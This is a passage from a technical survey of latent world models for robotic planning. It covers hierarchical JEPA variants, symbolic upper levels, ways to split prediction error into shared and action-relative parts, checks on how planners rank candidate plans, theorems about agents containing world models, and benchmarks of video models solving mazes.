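This sorting depends on the data. For each of six datasets, Zhang and colleagues divided the typical frequency of the fastest-changing part of the state by that of the slowest. The ratio was between 3.1 and 12.7 in AntMaze, FourRoom and a humanoid walking task, and in all three the second level lost fast details. In Push-T, Cube and DROID it was between 1.2 and 1.6, and the second level kept about as much as the first. One likely reason for the low ratios is that a hand or disk moves an object directly in these tasks, so the two change at similar speeds. The link between the ratio and the lost detail is only a correlation across six datasets, and speed is an imperfect measure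 of predictability because a leg swinging in a regular rhythm moves fast but is easy to predict.

### Separating the effects of timescale and representation

Unlike a flat planner, H-JEPA splits a long task into shorter ones and measures progress in a more abstract space. To separate the effects of these two changes, Zhang and colleagues ran a flat planner, without subgoals, on H-JEPA's level 1. They changed only its objective, passing the imagined end state and the goal through the upper encoders before measuring the distance between them.

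The table gives success rates on 50 tasks per environment, averaged over three trained models. The cost-only column uses the three-level model and whichever upper level gave the best cost.

| Task | Flat LeWorldModel | Flat planner, upper-level cost only | H-JEPA, 2 levels | H-JEPA, 3 levels | H-JEPA, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| FourRoom | 40.7% | 71.3% | 81.3% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
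| Cube | 32.0% | 28.0% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Push-T | 40.0% | 28.0% | 45.3% | 17.3% | 0.7% |

On FourRoom, the new cost accounts for more than half of the three-level model's gain. The same level-1 model reached only 43.3 per cent with its own latent distance, so better low-level predictions don't explain the improvement. On Cube and Push-T, where the upper levels discard little, the new cost gave no clear benefit.

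The AntMaze results are harder to interpret. The abstract cost alone adds only 4 points to the flat planner, while the full three-level hierarchy adds 55. Splitting the task into shorter parts is not enough either. With three levels, H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as a version of HWM that Zhang and colleagues built with the same data, training settings and number of levels, but a single latent space. The abstraction and the hierarchy therefore seem to depend on each other. An abstract cost is of limited use to a flat planner that must predict more than 100 simulator steps with a low-level model, and subgoals are less useful when they include leg positions that the upper level can't predict.

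The other comparisons with HWM were closer. H-JEPA had a moderate advantage on Cube with deeper hierarchies, and the two performed about equally on FourRoom and Push-T. The FourRoom result is surprising because the abstract cost had helped the flat planner so much there. Once the subgoals are close together, ordinary latent distance may be good enough. HWM also did better on average than flat LeWorldModel in all four environments, which suggests that splitting up the task helps even without separate representations.

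AntMaze also suits H-JEPA unusually well, because its success test ignores the robot's legs. For the final approach, Zhang and colleagues kept measuring the distance to the goal in an upper level's space in AntMaze and FourRoom, but used the lower level's own space in Push-T and Cube. They therefore still had to decide for each task how much detail the goal required.

### What deeper hierarchies need from the data

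Adding a fourth level lowered average success in every environment, although the drop on AntMaze was small relative to the variation between trained models. On Push-T, even adding a third level greatly reduced success.

Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is a shortage of training data. Each training clip must be long enough to supply four states at the top level, which takes 16 simulator steps for LeWorldModel, 61 for the three-level model and 121 for the four-level model. Push-T recordings average only 125 steps, and a clip can't run from one recording into the next. So in each pass through the data, the three-level model trained on 58 per cent as many clips as LeWorldModel, and the four-level model on 14 per cent. AntMaze recordings last 400 steps, so the four-level model there still trained on 73 per cent as many clips as LeWorldModel.

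With four levels on Push-T, a flat planner that used only level 1 succeeded in 1.3 per cent of trials, so the lowest level was already failing without the levels above it. With three levels, however, level 1 alone reached 30.7 per cent, and adding the upper levels reduced this to 17.3 per cent. The number of clips may not fully explain these failures, because the four-level Cube model trained on only 42 per cent as many clips as LeWorldModel and still succeeded in 55.3 per cent of trials.

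The kind of training data also matters. In a separate AntMaze test with two levels, Zhang and colleagues trained level 1 first, froze it, and then trained level 2, so that each could learn from different recordings. Some recordings showed the robot wandering noisily in random directions, and others showed it walking towards goals a few cells away. The success rate was 67 per cent with wandering data at level 1 and goal-directed data at level 2, and 2 per cent with the two swapped. Training both levels together on all the data gave 54 per cent. Apparently, the lower level needs data on the effects of many different actions, while the upper level needs data on movement towards goals.

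### When the slowest feature is the background

The rule of keeping predictable features failed on DROID, whose recordings come from many rooms. Within each recording, the arm moves while the furniture and lighting stay the same, so the room is the most predictable feature.

This leads to a different collapse from the one where every image gets the same latent state. Suppose the encoder gives each room its own latent state and never changes it during a recording. The predictor can then ignore the action and repeat its input with zero error. If the states for all the rooms form a Gaussian distribution, they also satisfy SIGReg, even though they contain no information about the arm. Zhang and colleagues proved that, given enough different scenes, no penalty on the overall distribution of latent states can rule this out. In a simulator with one fixed background, the same shortcut would give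 every image the same state, and SIGReg would penalize it.

The remedy was PLDM's inverse-dynamics loss, which is high when two successive latent states don't reveal the action between them. In tests of the lowest level, plans made with this loss scored 30.7 per cent. An arm that stays still scores 0 on this scale, and a copy of the human operator's path scores 100. Without the loss, the best setting peaked at 8.4 per cent during training and then fell far below zero. By then, swapping in the actions from another recording changed the model's predictions by less than 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also tried training the model to make its latent states change over time, a method that can be used on video without action labels, but no version produced plans that scored clearly better than staying still.

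With the inverse-dynamics loss at both levels, two-level H-JEPA scored higher than the flat model and HWM, and needed less planning computation than the flat model. The advantage over HWM can't come mainly from discarding fast details, because DROID is one of the datasets where the second level kept nearly everything. A learned upper space may also help by giving the same features different weights in the cost function.

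Zhang and colleagues tested these plans against recordings rather than on a robot. For each of 16 recordings of an arm moving an object, they computed one complete plan and measured how closely its path followed the operator's. They chose recordings with good lighting and large, clearly visible objects. When they checked the measure on Cube, every trial below a certain score failed, but so did most trials above it. On a simulated drawer task, the score was moderately correlated with how far the drawer closed. The DROID results are therefore reasonable evidence that H-JEPA plans better than the flat model, but they don't show how often H-JEPA would move an object successfully.

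### Using symbols at the upper level

An upper level can also use logical statements that people define in advance. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined such a level with a visual one in *H-WM*, which is a different system from HWM. According to the *H-WM* listing for ICLR 2026, symbolic planners can reason reliably over long tasks but usually work separately from what the robot sees.

In H-WM's logical level, a state X is a set of true statements, such as "the soup is on the table". An action has conditions that must hold before it starts, a set of statements it makes false (Del) and a set it makes true (Add). The next state is

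X′ = (X \ Del) ∪ Add.

Picking up the soup removes "the soup is on the table" and adds "the robot is holding the soup". Chen and colleagues trained a language model on many sequences of such steps, and it both proposes and scores plans. For each step of the plan, a visual world model then predicts the image features the scene should have when the step is finished. The policy π₀.₅ takes the logical step and these features as input and produces the movements. Another network detects when the step is complete and moves the system on to the next one.

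Chen and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks of five to seven steps each, such as putting three objects in a tray. The last column shows the hardest task, which involves a bowl, a bottle of salad dressing and a chocolate pudding.

| Guidance for π₀.₅ | Steps completed | Tasks finished | Hardest task finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Steps in ordinary language | 66.8% | 26.8% | 4% |
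| Logical steps | 73.2% | 48.4% | 4% |
| Logical steps and predicted image features | 84.9% | 64.8% | 42% |

Without guidance, π₀.₅ completed more than half of the steps but rarely a whole task. In one case, it closed a cabinet before putting everything inside. A logical plan can prevent this kind of mistake because the conditions for each action rule out the wrong order. The predicted images helped mainly on two of the five tasks, which both involved putting three objects in a tray. On the other three, they added 2 to 8 points. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to cases where several objects look alike and the robot needs to know which one to pick up.

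Symbolic statements such as "the drawer is open" also don't blur as the plan gets longer, as learned latent states can. But the language model can still predict the wrong statement, and because it also scores the plans, it may not detect the error.

The main drawback is the labelling. Chen and colleagues needed more than 980,000 images with matching logical states. They wrote rules to label the recordings automatically and then corrected the errors by hand. The logical vocabulary also has to be able to describe the task, and they expect difficulty with soft materials and with tasks that depend on continuous contact. For example, a robot can't work out how to smooth a crease just from knowing whether "the cloth is folded" is true. H-JEPA needs no such labels and can represent continuous quantities, but its users have to test whether the upper level kept the features their task depends on.

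## Testing whether a model predicts consequences

Researchers often judge a world model by its prediction loss on recordings it hasn't seen. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this loss can be a poor guide to how well the model works in a planner. They trained 1,000 models of CartPole and 2,400 of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and used each for planning with CEM. They measured accuracy by likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns more probability to what happened next. Models that were more accurate on recordings of expert control tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend between reward and accuracy on data from the whole range of states.

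They then deliberately damaged one CartPole model by searching for new weights in its last layer, about 1 per cent of the total, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood on held-out data rose slightly. This shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good control, but not that ordinary training often produces such a model.

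Loss on recorded data measures how well a model predicts the result of the action someone took in each situation, but a planner has to compare alternative actions. *Do-JEPA* (2026) describes this comparison as a counterfactual question.

### Comparing actions from the same start

A more direct test tries several action sequences from one situation, both in the model and in the simulator.

1. Save the complete state of the simulator, including speeds and contacts that an image may not show.
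2. Choose a set of action sequences, such as the final candidates from a planner's search.
3. Run each sequence in the simulator, restoring the saved state every time, and record the final image and the physical result.
4. Run each sequence through the world model from the same start.
5. Compare the predicted end states with the encoded final images, and check whether the planning cost ranks the sequences in the same order as their physical results.

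The tester chooses the actions, so a hidden factor that guided the original operator, such as the weight of a box, can't distort the comparison. Alrasheed and colleagues also replay the same actions from a saved state to check that the simulator restores it correctly. A real robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, so this test is mainly for simulators.

The test result depends on which action sequences are compared. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared LeWorldModel's planning cost with the true distance to the goal on Push-T. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.40 for random plans, 0.23 halfway through the CEM search, and 0.04 among the final 30 elites. The final candidates are nearly equally good, so even small errors can reorder them. A model can therefore rank random plans fairly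 well but be unable to pick the best of the final candidates.

A wrong prediction can also be hard to tell apart from missing information. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) separates the two with three checks. The first two test whether a simple formula can recover the relevant quantity from encoded real images, and whether it can detect the real effect of changing an action. If both succeed, the third compares the effect the model predicts with the real one.

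On HalfCheetah, where the quantity was torso speed, three LeWorldModel models passed the first two checks and failed the last. Their predictions of how a changed action would affect torso speed five steps later were worse than assuming no effect. Comparing whole latent states would not have revealed this, because the predicted change in the whole state had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change. But the part of the predicted change that encodes torso speed had almost no relation to the real effect and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

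The failure was less severe in other tests. None of five models with a frozen image encoder did worse than assuming no effect. On a second task, spinning a hinged object with a finger, only one of three LeWorldModel models did worse than that. In every case, though, the same formula recovered outcomes less accurately from the models' predictions than from real images.

### Shared and action-relative error

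Testing several actions from one start makes it possible to split the prediction error into two parts. For action sequence k, let zₖ be the encoded real outcome, ẑₖ the prediction, and eₖ = ẑₖ − zₖ the error. The average error over all K sequences is ē. Writing each error as eₖ = ē + (eₖ − ē) and expanding the square gives

(1/K) Σ ‖eₖ‖² = ‖ē‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖eₖ − ē‖².

The cross term disappears because the deviations eₖ − ē sum to zero. The term ‖ē‖² is the *shared error*, which is the same for every action. The remainder is the *action-relative error*, which measures how wrong the model is about the differences between actions.

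Suppose two actions would move a cart to positions 2 and 4. Model A predicts 6 and 8, and model B predicts 3 and 3. The table also gives the squared distance from each outcome to two possible goals.

| | Outcomes | Mean squared error | Shared part | Action-relative part | Costs, goal at 10 | Costs, goal at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2, 4 | – | – | – | 64, 36 | 9, 1 |
| Model A | 6, 8 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 16, 4 | 1, 9 |
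| Model B | 3, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 49, 49 | 4, 4 |

Model B has a much smaller error but gives no basis for choosing between the actions. Model A has the difference between them exactly right. The second action is better whether the goal is at 10 or 5, but model A leads to choosing it only when the goal is at 10.

A shared error of 4 has the same effect on the choice as moving the goal back by 4. A goal at 10 becomes a goal at 6, which is still closer to 4 than to 2, but a goal at 5 becomes a goal at 1. In general, the shared error changes the difference in cost between sequences i and j by

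2ē · (ẑᵢ − ẑⱼ).

For model A this is 2 × 4 × (6 − 8) = −16. The true difference is 28 when the goal is at 10, so the order stays the same, but only 8 when the goal is at 5, so the order reverses. With many latent dimensions, a large shared error can also be harmless, because the formula gives zero when the error is perpendicular to the differences between candidates.

### Which part of the error matters in trained models

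In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Rui Min and colleagues applied this split to PLDM, DINO-WM, DreamerV3 and PreJEPA, which, like DINO-WM, has a frozen DINOv2 encoder. They tested each model on TwoRoom, Push-T, Reacher and Cube, for 16 model-task combinations. Each task had 256 starting states, and each state had 300 candidate plans from the last round of LeWorldModel's CEM search.

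The shared error was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations. They then used the real outcomes to correct one part at a time and ranked the candidates again. In 6 of the 16, correcting only the action-relative part gave both a better overall ranking and a better top 30 than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. The other ten were inconclusive on at least one of these two measures. Correcting only the shared part was not clearly better on either measure in any combination.

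DINO-WM on Reacher is an extreme example. In an earlier sample of 64 starts, its predicted ranking of the candidates had a correlation of 0.633 with the physical results. Removing the shared part of the error, which made up 92 per cent of the squared error, raised the correlation only to 0.635. Correcting the remaining 8 per cent raised it to 0.836.

These corrections don't show which part is easier to learn, because correcting the shared part uses one average of the real outcomes, while correcting the action-relative part uses separate information about each of the 300 outcomes. Which correction works better also depends on the setting. In another experiment, Min and colleagues averaged LeWorldModel's 30 best plans and executed the averaged plan. There, correcting the shared part worked better on Push-T and Reacher.

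They also tested whether the ranking fails because of prediction errors or would fail even without them. For LeWorldModel, they scored the same candidates once by their predicted end states and once by the encoded images of their real end states. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the physical result, over 64 starts per task.

| Task | Predicted end states | Real end states |
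|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| TwoRoom | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Reacher | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Cube | 0.02 | 0.03 |

On Reacher, latent distance ranks real outcomes almost perfectly, so prediction errors cause most of the problem. On Cube, latent distance fails to rank even the real outcomes correctly. It also failed there for the other four models, with correlations between −0.05 and 0. A better predictor would not improve the ranking on Cube, because the problem is in the latent states or in how the cost function compares them with the goal.

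### Training on the differences between actions

Squared error can itself teach a model to understate the effects of actions. Let r be the size of the predicted differences between actions relative to the real ones, and let c be the cosine similarity between the two. The action-relative error, as a fraction of the real differences, is

1 + r² − 2rc,

which is smallest at r = c when c is positive. If c is 0.3, a model minimizes its loss by predicting differences only 30 per cent as large as the real ones. Model B, which predicts no difference at all, is the limiting case. When Min and colleagues trained LeWorldModel's predictor further with squared error on Push-T, r fell from 0.71 to 0.25 for predictions 20 steps ahead, with no clear improvement in direction.

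They then tested six training objectives, several of which targeted the differences between actions, in 72 runs across four tasks and three training seeds. Some objectives reduced the action-relative error. They compared two of the new objectives with ordinary squared error in actual planning, using the same training budget and 256 episodes per task, and neither gave a clear gain on any task. On Reacher, one objective cut the action-relative error five steps ahead by 8.4 per cent, but the planner's success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −8.1 to 3.5. Gains of a few points remain possible, but better predictions of action effects have not yet led to reliably better planning in this setup.

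### Recovering the action from its effect

One useful test that doesn't need a simulator is to give the model the wrong actions and see whether its predictions get worse. Min and colleagues did this by shuffling recorded actions for 20 combinations of model and task. The loss rose in all of them, by 34 per cent for DreamerV3 on Push-T and by a factor of more than 200 for LeWorldModel on TwoRoom. All of these models were therefore using the actions, but the test doesn't show whether they predict the actions' effects correctly.

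In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) infer the action from its effect. They train one small inverse-dynamics network on pairs of encoded images, and another on pairs in which the model predicted the second state. They test both networks on both kinds of pair, which gives four error scores.

Testing each network on the other kind of transition is important because the predictor receives the action as an input and could copy it into a spare dimension of its output. Real latent states contain no such copy, so a network trained on predictions would then recover every action perfectly from predicted transitions but fail on real ones.

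On Cube, the error in recovering actions from real transitions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning failure, compared with 0.50 for prediction loss. Chen and colleagues then trained LeWorldModel to make actions easier to recover. Success on Cube rose from 74 to 84 per cent when they did this for real transitions, and to 78 per cent when they did it for predicted transitions. On TwoRoom and Push-T, the two versions helped by similar amounts.

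Once the latent states are stored, the test takes three to five seconds per model. A score based on it ranked 83 per cent of pairs of Cube models correctly, and 98.8 per cent of pairs whose success rates differed by more than 5 points. But Chen and colleagues fitted the score's one adjustable weight on the same models. When the weight was fitted on models like LeWorldModel, the score correctly ranked only 69 per cent of pairs made up of one such model and a DINO-WM model, compared with about half by guessing. The score is therefore better suited to screening versions of one model than to comparing different designs. Like the inverse-dynamics loss, it can also miss an object that isn't needed to identify the action, such as the block in Push-T.

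### Choosing a model by its decisions

Even good indirect measures can miss large differences in planning. Wang and colleagues trained LeWorldModel for one epoch on Push-T, with and without extra losses for predicting actions. Simple formulas recovered positions and actions about equally well from every version, yet planning success ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 per cent. The rank correlation on random plans was more informative, at 0.28 for the original and 0.41 to 0.42 for the versions with extra losses. But two of those versions had nearly the same correlation and succeeded in 64.0 and 92.7 per cent of trials.

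Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, instead measured how good each model's choices were. At every start, they took 128 candidates from the end of a CEM search and ran all of them in the simulator. Every model chose from this fixed pool, so differences in the results came from how the models ranked the candidates, not from what the search had found.

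Further training of LeWorldModel and DINO-WM reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, but choices made with the models improved by very different amounts. In initial tests, the error fell by 23 per cent both for DINO-WM on Push-T and for LeWorldModel on Cube. On new starts, the training closed 57 per cent of the gap to choices based on real outcomes for DINO-WM, and 8 per cent for LeWorldModel.

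To explain this, Lu and colleagues define the *decision-relevant residual*. Let ĉₖ be the cost of candidate k's predicted outcome and cₖ the cost of its real outcome. Adding a constant to all the predicted costs, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes which one is lowest. The residual is what remains after the best such adjustment:

DRR = min over a > 0 and b of maxₖ |aĉₖ + b − cₖ|.

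The real cost of the chosen candidate can exceed the lowest real cost by at most twice this residual. In the cart example with the goal at 10, an adjustment turns model A's costs of 16 and 4 into the real costs of 64 and 36, so the residual is zero. With the goal at 5, model A's costs are 1 and 9, and no positive multiplier can reverse their order to match the real costs. The best fit approaches a constant 5, which leaves a residual of 4, and the real cost of the wrong choice is 8 higher than that of the right one.

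Across the 18 combinations, the improvement in choices had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the reduction in an averaged version of this residual and 0.61 with the reduction in prediction error. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because the 18 combinations come from only six model-task pairs. Lu and colleagues had also preregistered a different measure, the share of candidate pairs in the right order, which reached 0.73.

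Lu and colleagues' results on Cube seem to conflict with those of Min and colleagues. Before the extra training, bad choices that real outcomes would have prevented outnumbered those caused by the cost on every task, including Cube. The conflict may be because Lu and colleagues looked only at the single best candidate, while Min and colleagues looked at the whole ranking and the top 30. Latent distance may rank a plan that ends almost exactly at the goal first but put the rest in no useful order. That would be enough for a final choice but would give CEM little guidance on where to search next.

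Fixed pools are more useful for judging a change in training than for choosing among nearly identical models. Using them to pick the best of three training seeds closed only another 0.3 per cent of the gap in the median case. Combining the three models' scores, with a penalty where they disagreed, closed 1.6 per cent. On Push-T, the combination raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 89.6 to 92.0 per cent, while a single model given three times as many samples reached 89.3 per cent. Over nine preregistered comparisons, however, the average gain was only half a percentage point.

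### Finding the fault behind a failed plan

Average scores don't show why a particular trial failed. *PhyLatent* (2026) restores the simulator to the moment of a bad decision and compares the planner's predicted cost with the cost of the image that the same actions produce. A large gap suggests that the predictor caused the failure.

*Search or Scoring?* attributes each failure to the search or the scoring. It compares this with a method from machine translation, in which researchers take a correct translation that a model failed to produce and score it with that model. A developer can do the same with a recorded plan that is known to work. If the planner's scoring rates that plan above the one the planner chose, the search missed a better option. If it rates the failed plan higher, more searching is unlikely to help.

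More searching can make a plan worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) executed the current plan after each of CEM's 30 rounds, with LeWorldModel on Cube and TwoRoom, and with DINO-WM on Wall. In some trials, an early round found a working plan, but later rounds replaced it with one that exploited the model's errors. No score in the study reliably separated failed plans from successful ones.

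It makes sense to check the latent states first, then the cost function on real outcomes, then the predictions, and finally the search, because a fault in an earlier part can look like a fault in a later one.

| Symptom | Where the fault lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A small network can't recover an important quantity from encoded real images | Representation | Gripper rotation in LeWorldModel on Cube |
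| All candidates get almost the same cost, even when their real outcomes differ | Representation, if it has collapsed | Without SIGReg, the highest cost among random plans was about 1.005 times the lowest, compared with 3 to 30 times with it (Wang and colleagues) |
| The quantity is recoverable, but the cost ranks real outcomes badly | Cost | Distant goals on TwoRoom, where latent distance stops rising |
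| The cost ranks real outcomes well but predicted outcomes badly | Prediction | LeWorldModel on Reacher, 0.98 against 0.46 (Min and colleagues) |
| Actions are easy to recover from predictions, but the same network fails on real transitions | Prediction | LeWorldModel trained to make actions recoverable from its predictions (Chen and colleagues) |
| The cost picks out successful plans when they are present, but the candidates rarely include one | Search, or a cost that guides it badly | CEM with true dynamics on Cube (Gao and colleagues) |
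| A later search round replaces a working plan with a failing one that has a lower predicted cost | Prediction, with errors that the search exploits | CEM and MPPI on three world models (*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*) |

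## Whether prediction without a search produces plans

A planner built on a world model compares the predicted results of several candidate actions. Other systems produce a plan as a single prediction. DreamZero, for example, generates one video of the robot completing its task and then follows it. A video generator given a picture of a maze can show a dot moving to the exit. A chess network can output a move in one pass, and a language model can write a plan word by word. If these plans are good, accurate prediction may be more useful for choosing actions than the failures of planners on TwoRoom and Cube suggest.

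### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve enough different multi-step goals, its policy contains a predictive model of its environment. The proof does not show the converse, that a predictive model is enough to produce plans.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent has at least two actions, sees the complete state and never acts at random. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "clean the kitchen, then return to the charger", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* n is the length of its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best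 possible chance. For example, if the best possible chance is 80 per cent, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's first actions when it is given either-or goals. Suppose pushing a box from a certain spot moves it with probability 0.7, and otherwise the gripper slips. The agent must return to the spot and push ten times. It succeeds if it starts with action A and at most r pushes move the box, or if it starts with action B and more than r pushes do. A competent agent starts with the action paired with the more likely result.

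| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | A |

The best choice switches at r = 7, so the estimated probability is 7/10. By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the questioner can build a complete model from the agent's choices alone. A less competent agent gives a less precise estimate. An agent with a failure rate of 50 per cent could choose the less likely option at r = 6 or 7, where that option is more than half as likely as the other, but not at r = 5 or 8. The estimate would then lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

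For a transition with true probability P, the error of the recovered probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of depth 51 and 0.05 for depth 201. Even an agent with a failure rate of 90 per cent must have a model accurate to 0.1 if that rate holds for goals of depth 501. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability, so an agent can be competent without modelling unlikely accidents accurately.

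Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models still had low average errors, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem applies only to agents that pursue goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that one can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent concerned only with the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the state it wants, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

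*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of the state, provided the failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal, and its choices would contain no information. With 50 tries and P = 0.5, the new bound is about 0.11 for a perfect agent and 0.18 for one with a failure rate of 40 per cent. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't act at random.

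The extension to partial observation is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states, and the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. After the first action, the agent can move at random, since it has unlimited time to return to the right state. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the underlying environment.

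Both theorems are about the information in a policy, not how the policy uses it. An agent that looked up the right action for every goal and history in a table would satisfy them without predicting anything when it acts. They also imply little about an agent trained for a single goal. Similarly, many different models can be value equivalent when only a few policies and value functions are considered.

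### Why an exact model does not guarantee a plan

The converse of the theorem does not hold. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model can determine a good policy for any well-defined goal without further experience. But finding that policy may take far too much computation.

Suppose a door has 40 switches and opens only when every condition on a list holds. Each condition involves three switches, for example "switch 3 is up, switch 17 is down or switch 22 is up". A model that contains the list can predict perfectly, and almost instantly, whether any given setting opens the door. Finding a setting that works is much harder, because there are 2⁴⁰ possible settings, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra switch doubles the number. This is the satisfiability problem, which is *NP-complete* (as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly). Good algorithms solve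 many large cases, but better predictions can't help because the model's predictions are already perfect.

Plans with many steps can be harder still. In 1994, Tom Bylander analysed models like the logical level of H-WM, where each action makes some statements true and others false. He proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. One reason is that even the shortest plan can be very long. The rules of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle fit in two sentences, but solving it with 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

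Gao and colleagues' limit on planning applies to searches that can only test plans and see the resulting cost, but these hardness results apply even when the planner can read the model's rules. They describe worst cases, and many practical problems are easier. Planning is also easy when the computer can list all the states, as in the 20-state environment above, because it can work backwards from the goal.

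A neural network that outputs an action in one pass does a fixed amount of computation. To solve a hard planning problem, a network must either have learned shortcuts during training or spread the work over many passes. Video models refine a video over many passes, and language models run one pass for each token they write, so both have some extra computation for working out a plan as they go.

### Video models as maze solvers

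Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, gave Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 pictures of mazes and instructed it to slide a red circle along the white path to a green circle. Veo 3 had not been trained for the task. Software traced the red circle through each eight-second video and rejected it if the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. On 50 mazes of 5 × 5 cells, Veo 3 solved 78 per cent within ten attempts. Its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14 per cent and often made illegal moves early in the video.

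Much of this result comes from allowing ten attempts. If attempts are independent, an average success rate of 14 per cent per attempt could be enough to solve 78 per cent of mazes within ten. A checker also has to pick out the video that worked, so the procedure is in effect a small search with a perfect scoring rule.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, did better than Veo 3 on small mazes drawn with text characters but worse on 9 × 9 mazes. A language model rewrites the instructions before Veo 3 receives them and could in principle have solved the maze itself. Gemini could not reliably solve mazes given as images, which helps to rule out this explanation of Veo 3's success.

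Other tests had stricter rules. *Reasoning via Video* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VR-Bench, which covers five types of maze and measures separately whether the moving object ends at the goal and whether it follows exactly the shortest path. *MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used 240 mazes and required each video to leave the maze unchanged and show a route to the goal that crossed no walls. In November 2026, *ViDecide* tested newer models on multi-step visual tasks and counted a task as solved only if every change in the video obeyed the rules and the video ended in the goal state.

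| Test | What counts as success | Models without training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 mazes (Wiedemer and colleagues) | A legal route in at least one of ten attempts | Veo 3 78%, Veo 2 14% |
| VR-Bench, regular mazes (Wan and colleagues) | The object ends at the goal | Sora 2 75.0%, Veo 3.1 Pro 47.2% |
| VR-Bench, regular mazes (Wan and colleagues) | Exactly the shortest path | Sora 2 1.4%, Veo 3.1 Pro 0% |
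| Mazes in MMGR (Cai and colleagues) | Unaltered maze, no walls crossed, goal reached | Veo 3 3.7%, Sora 2 0% |
| Multi-step visual tasks (*ViDecide*) | Every change legal, goal state at the end | Seedance 2.5 0–20%, Veo 3.1 0–5% |

The exact-path score probably understates what the models can do, because a maze may have several valid routes and a small tracking error can make a correct video fail. Any legal route counts as correct under the MMGR score, and its automatic checks agreed with human judgements in at least 95 per cent of cases. Gemini 3 Pro solved 59.3 per cent of the MMGR mazes in text. It also solved 63.8 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles, on which all three video models scored zero.

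The same video models did much better on everyday physics. Sora 2 scored 76 per cent on short scenes of colliding objects and moving fluids, although the scores came from an AI judge that agreed with people only about 65 per cent of the time. Han, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap across 20 kinds of reasoning task in *ViGoR-Bench*. Sora 2 Pro's videos scored 85.5 out of 100 for visual quality, but only 10.1 per cent ended with the correct solution. Success on mazes fell sharply as the grids grew. These models are good at continuing a scene plausibly, but much less reliable at following fixed rules until they reach a distant goal.

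Training on mazes greatly improves the results. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of the open video model Wan2.2 on videos of shortest paths. The model's exact-path score rose from 0 to 33.3 per cent on regular mazes and from 0 to 65.3 per cent on three-dimensional ones, but only to 4.2 per cent on Sokoban. Han and colleagues trained an image-editing model, which draws the whole route at once, first on solved 8 × 8 mazes and then with reinforcement learning. Its success rate on mazes of up to 7 × 7 cells rose from 2 to 97 per cent.

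Neither trained model searches when it answers, so planning does not always require a search at test time. But both relied on search beforehand. A breadth-first search had found the shortest paths in Wan and colleagues' training videos, and reinforcement learning works by trying many answers and making the successful ones more likely. Much of the strength of MuZero's policy also comes from searches made during training.

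### When a video model settles on a route

In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) studied how a route through a maze forms inside the video models Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5. In most of their mazes, an elf must cross a grid to reach a gift without stepping into a frozen lake.

Both models generate a video x₀ from random noise ε much as LeFlow generates paths, in a series of *denoising* steps. A partly finished video is x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and subtracting t times the network's estimate v of the direction ε − x₀ gives the current guess at the finished video:

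x̂₀ = x_t − t·v(x_t, t).

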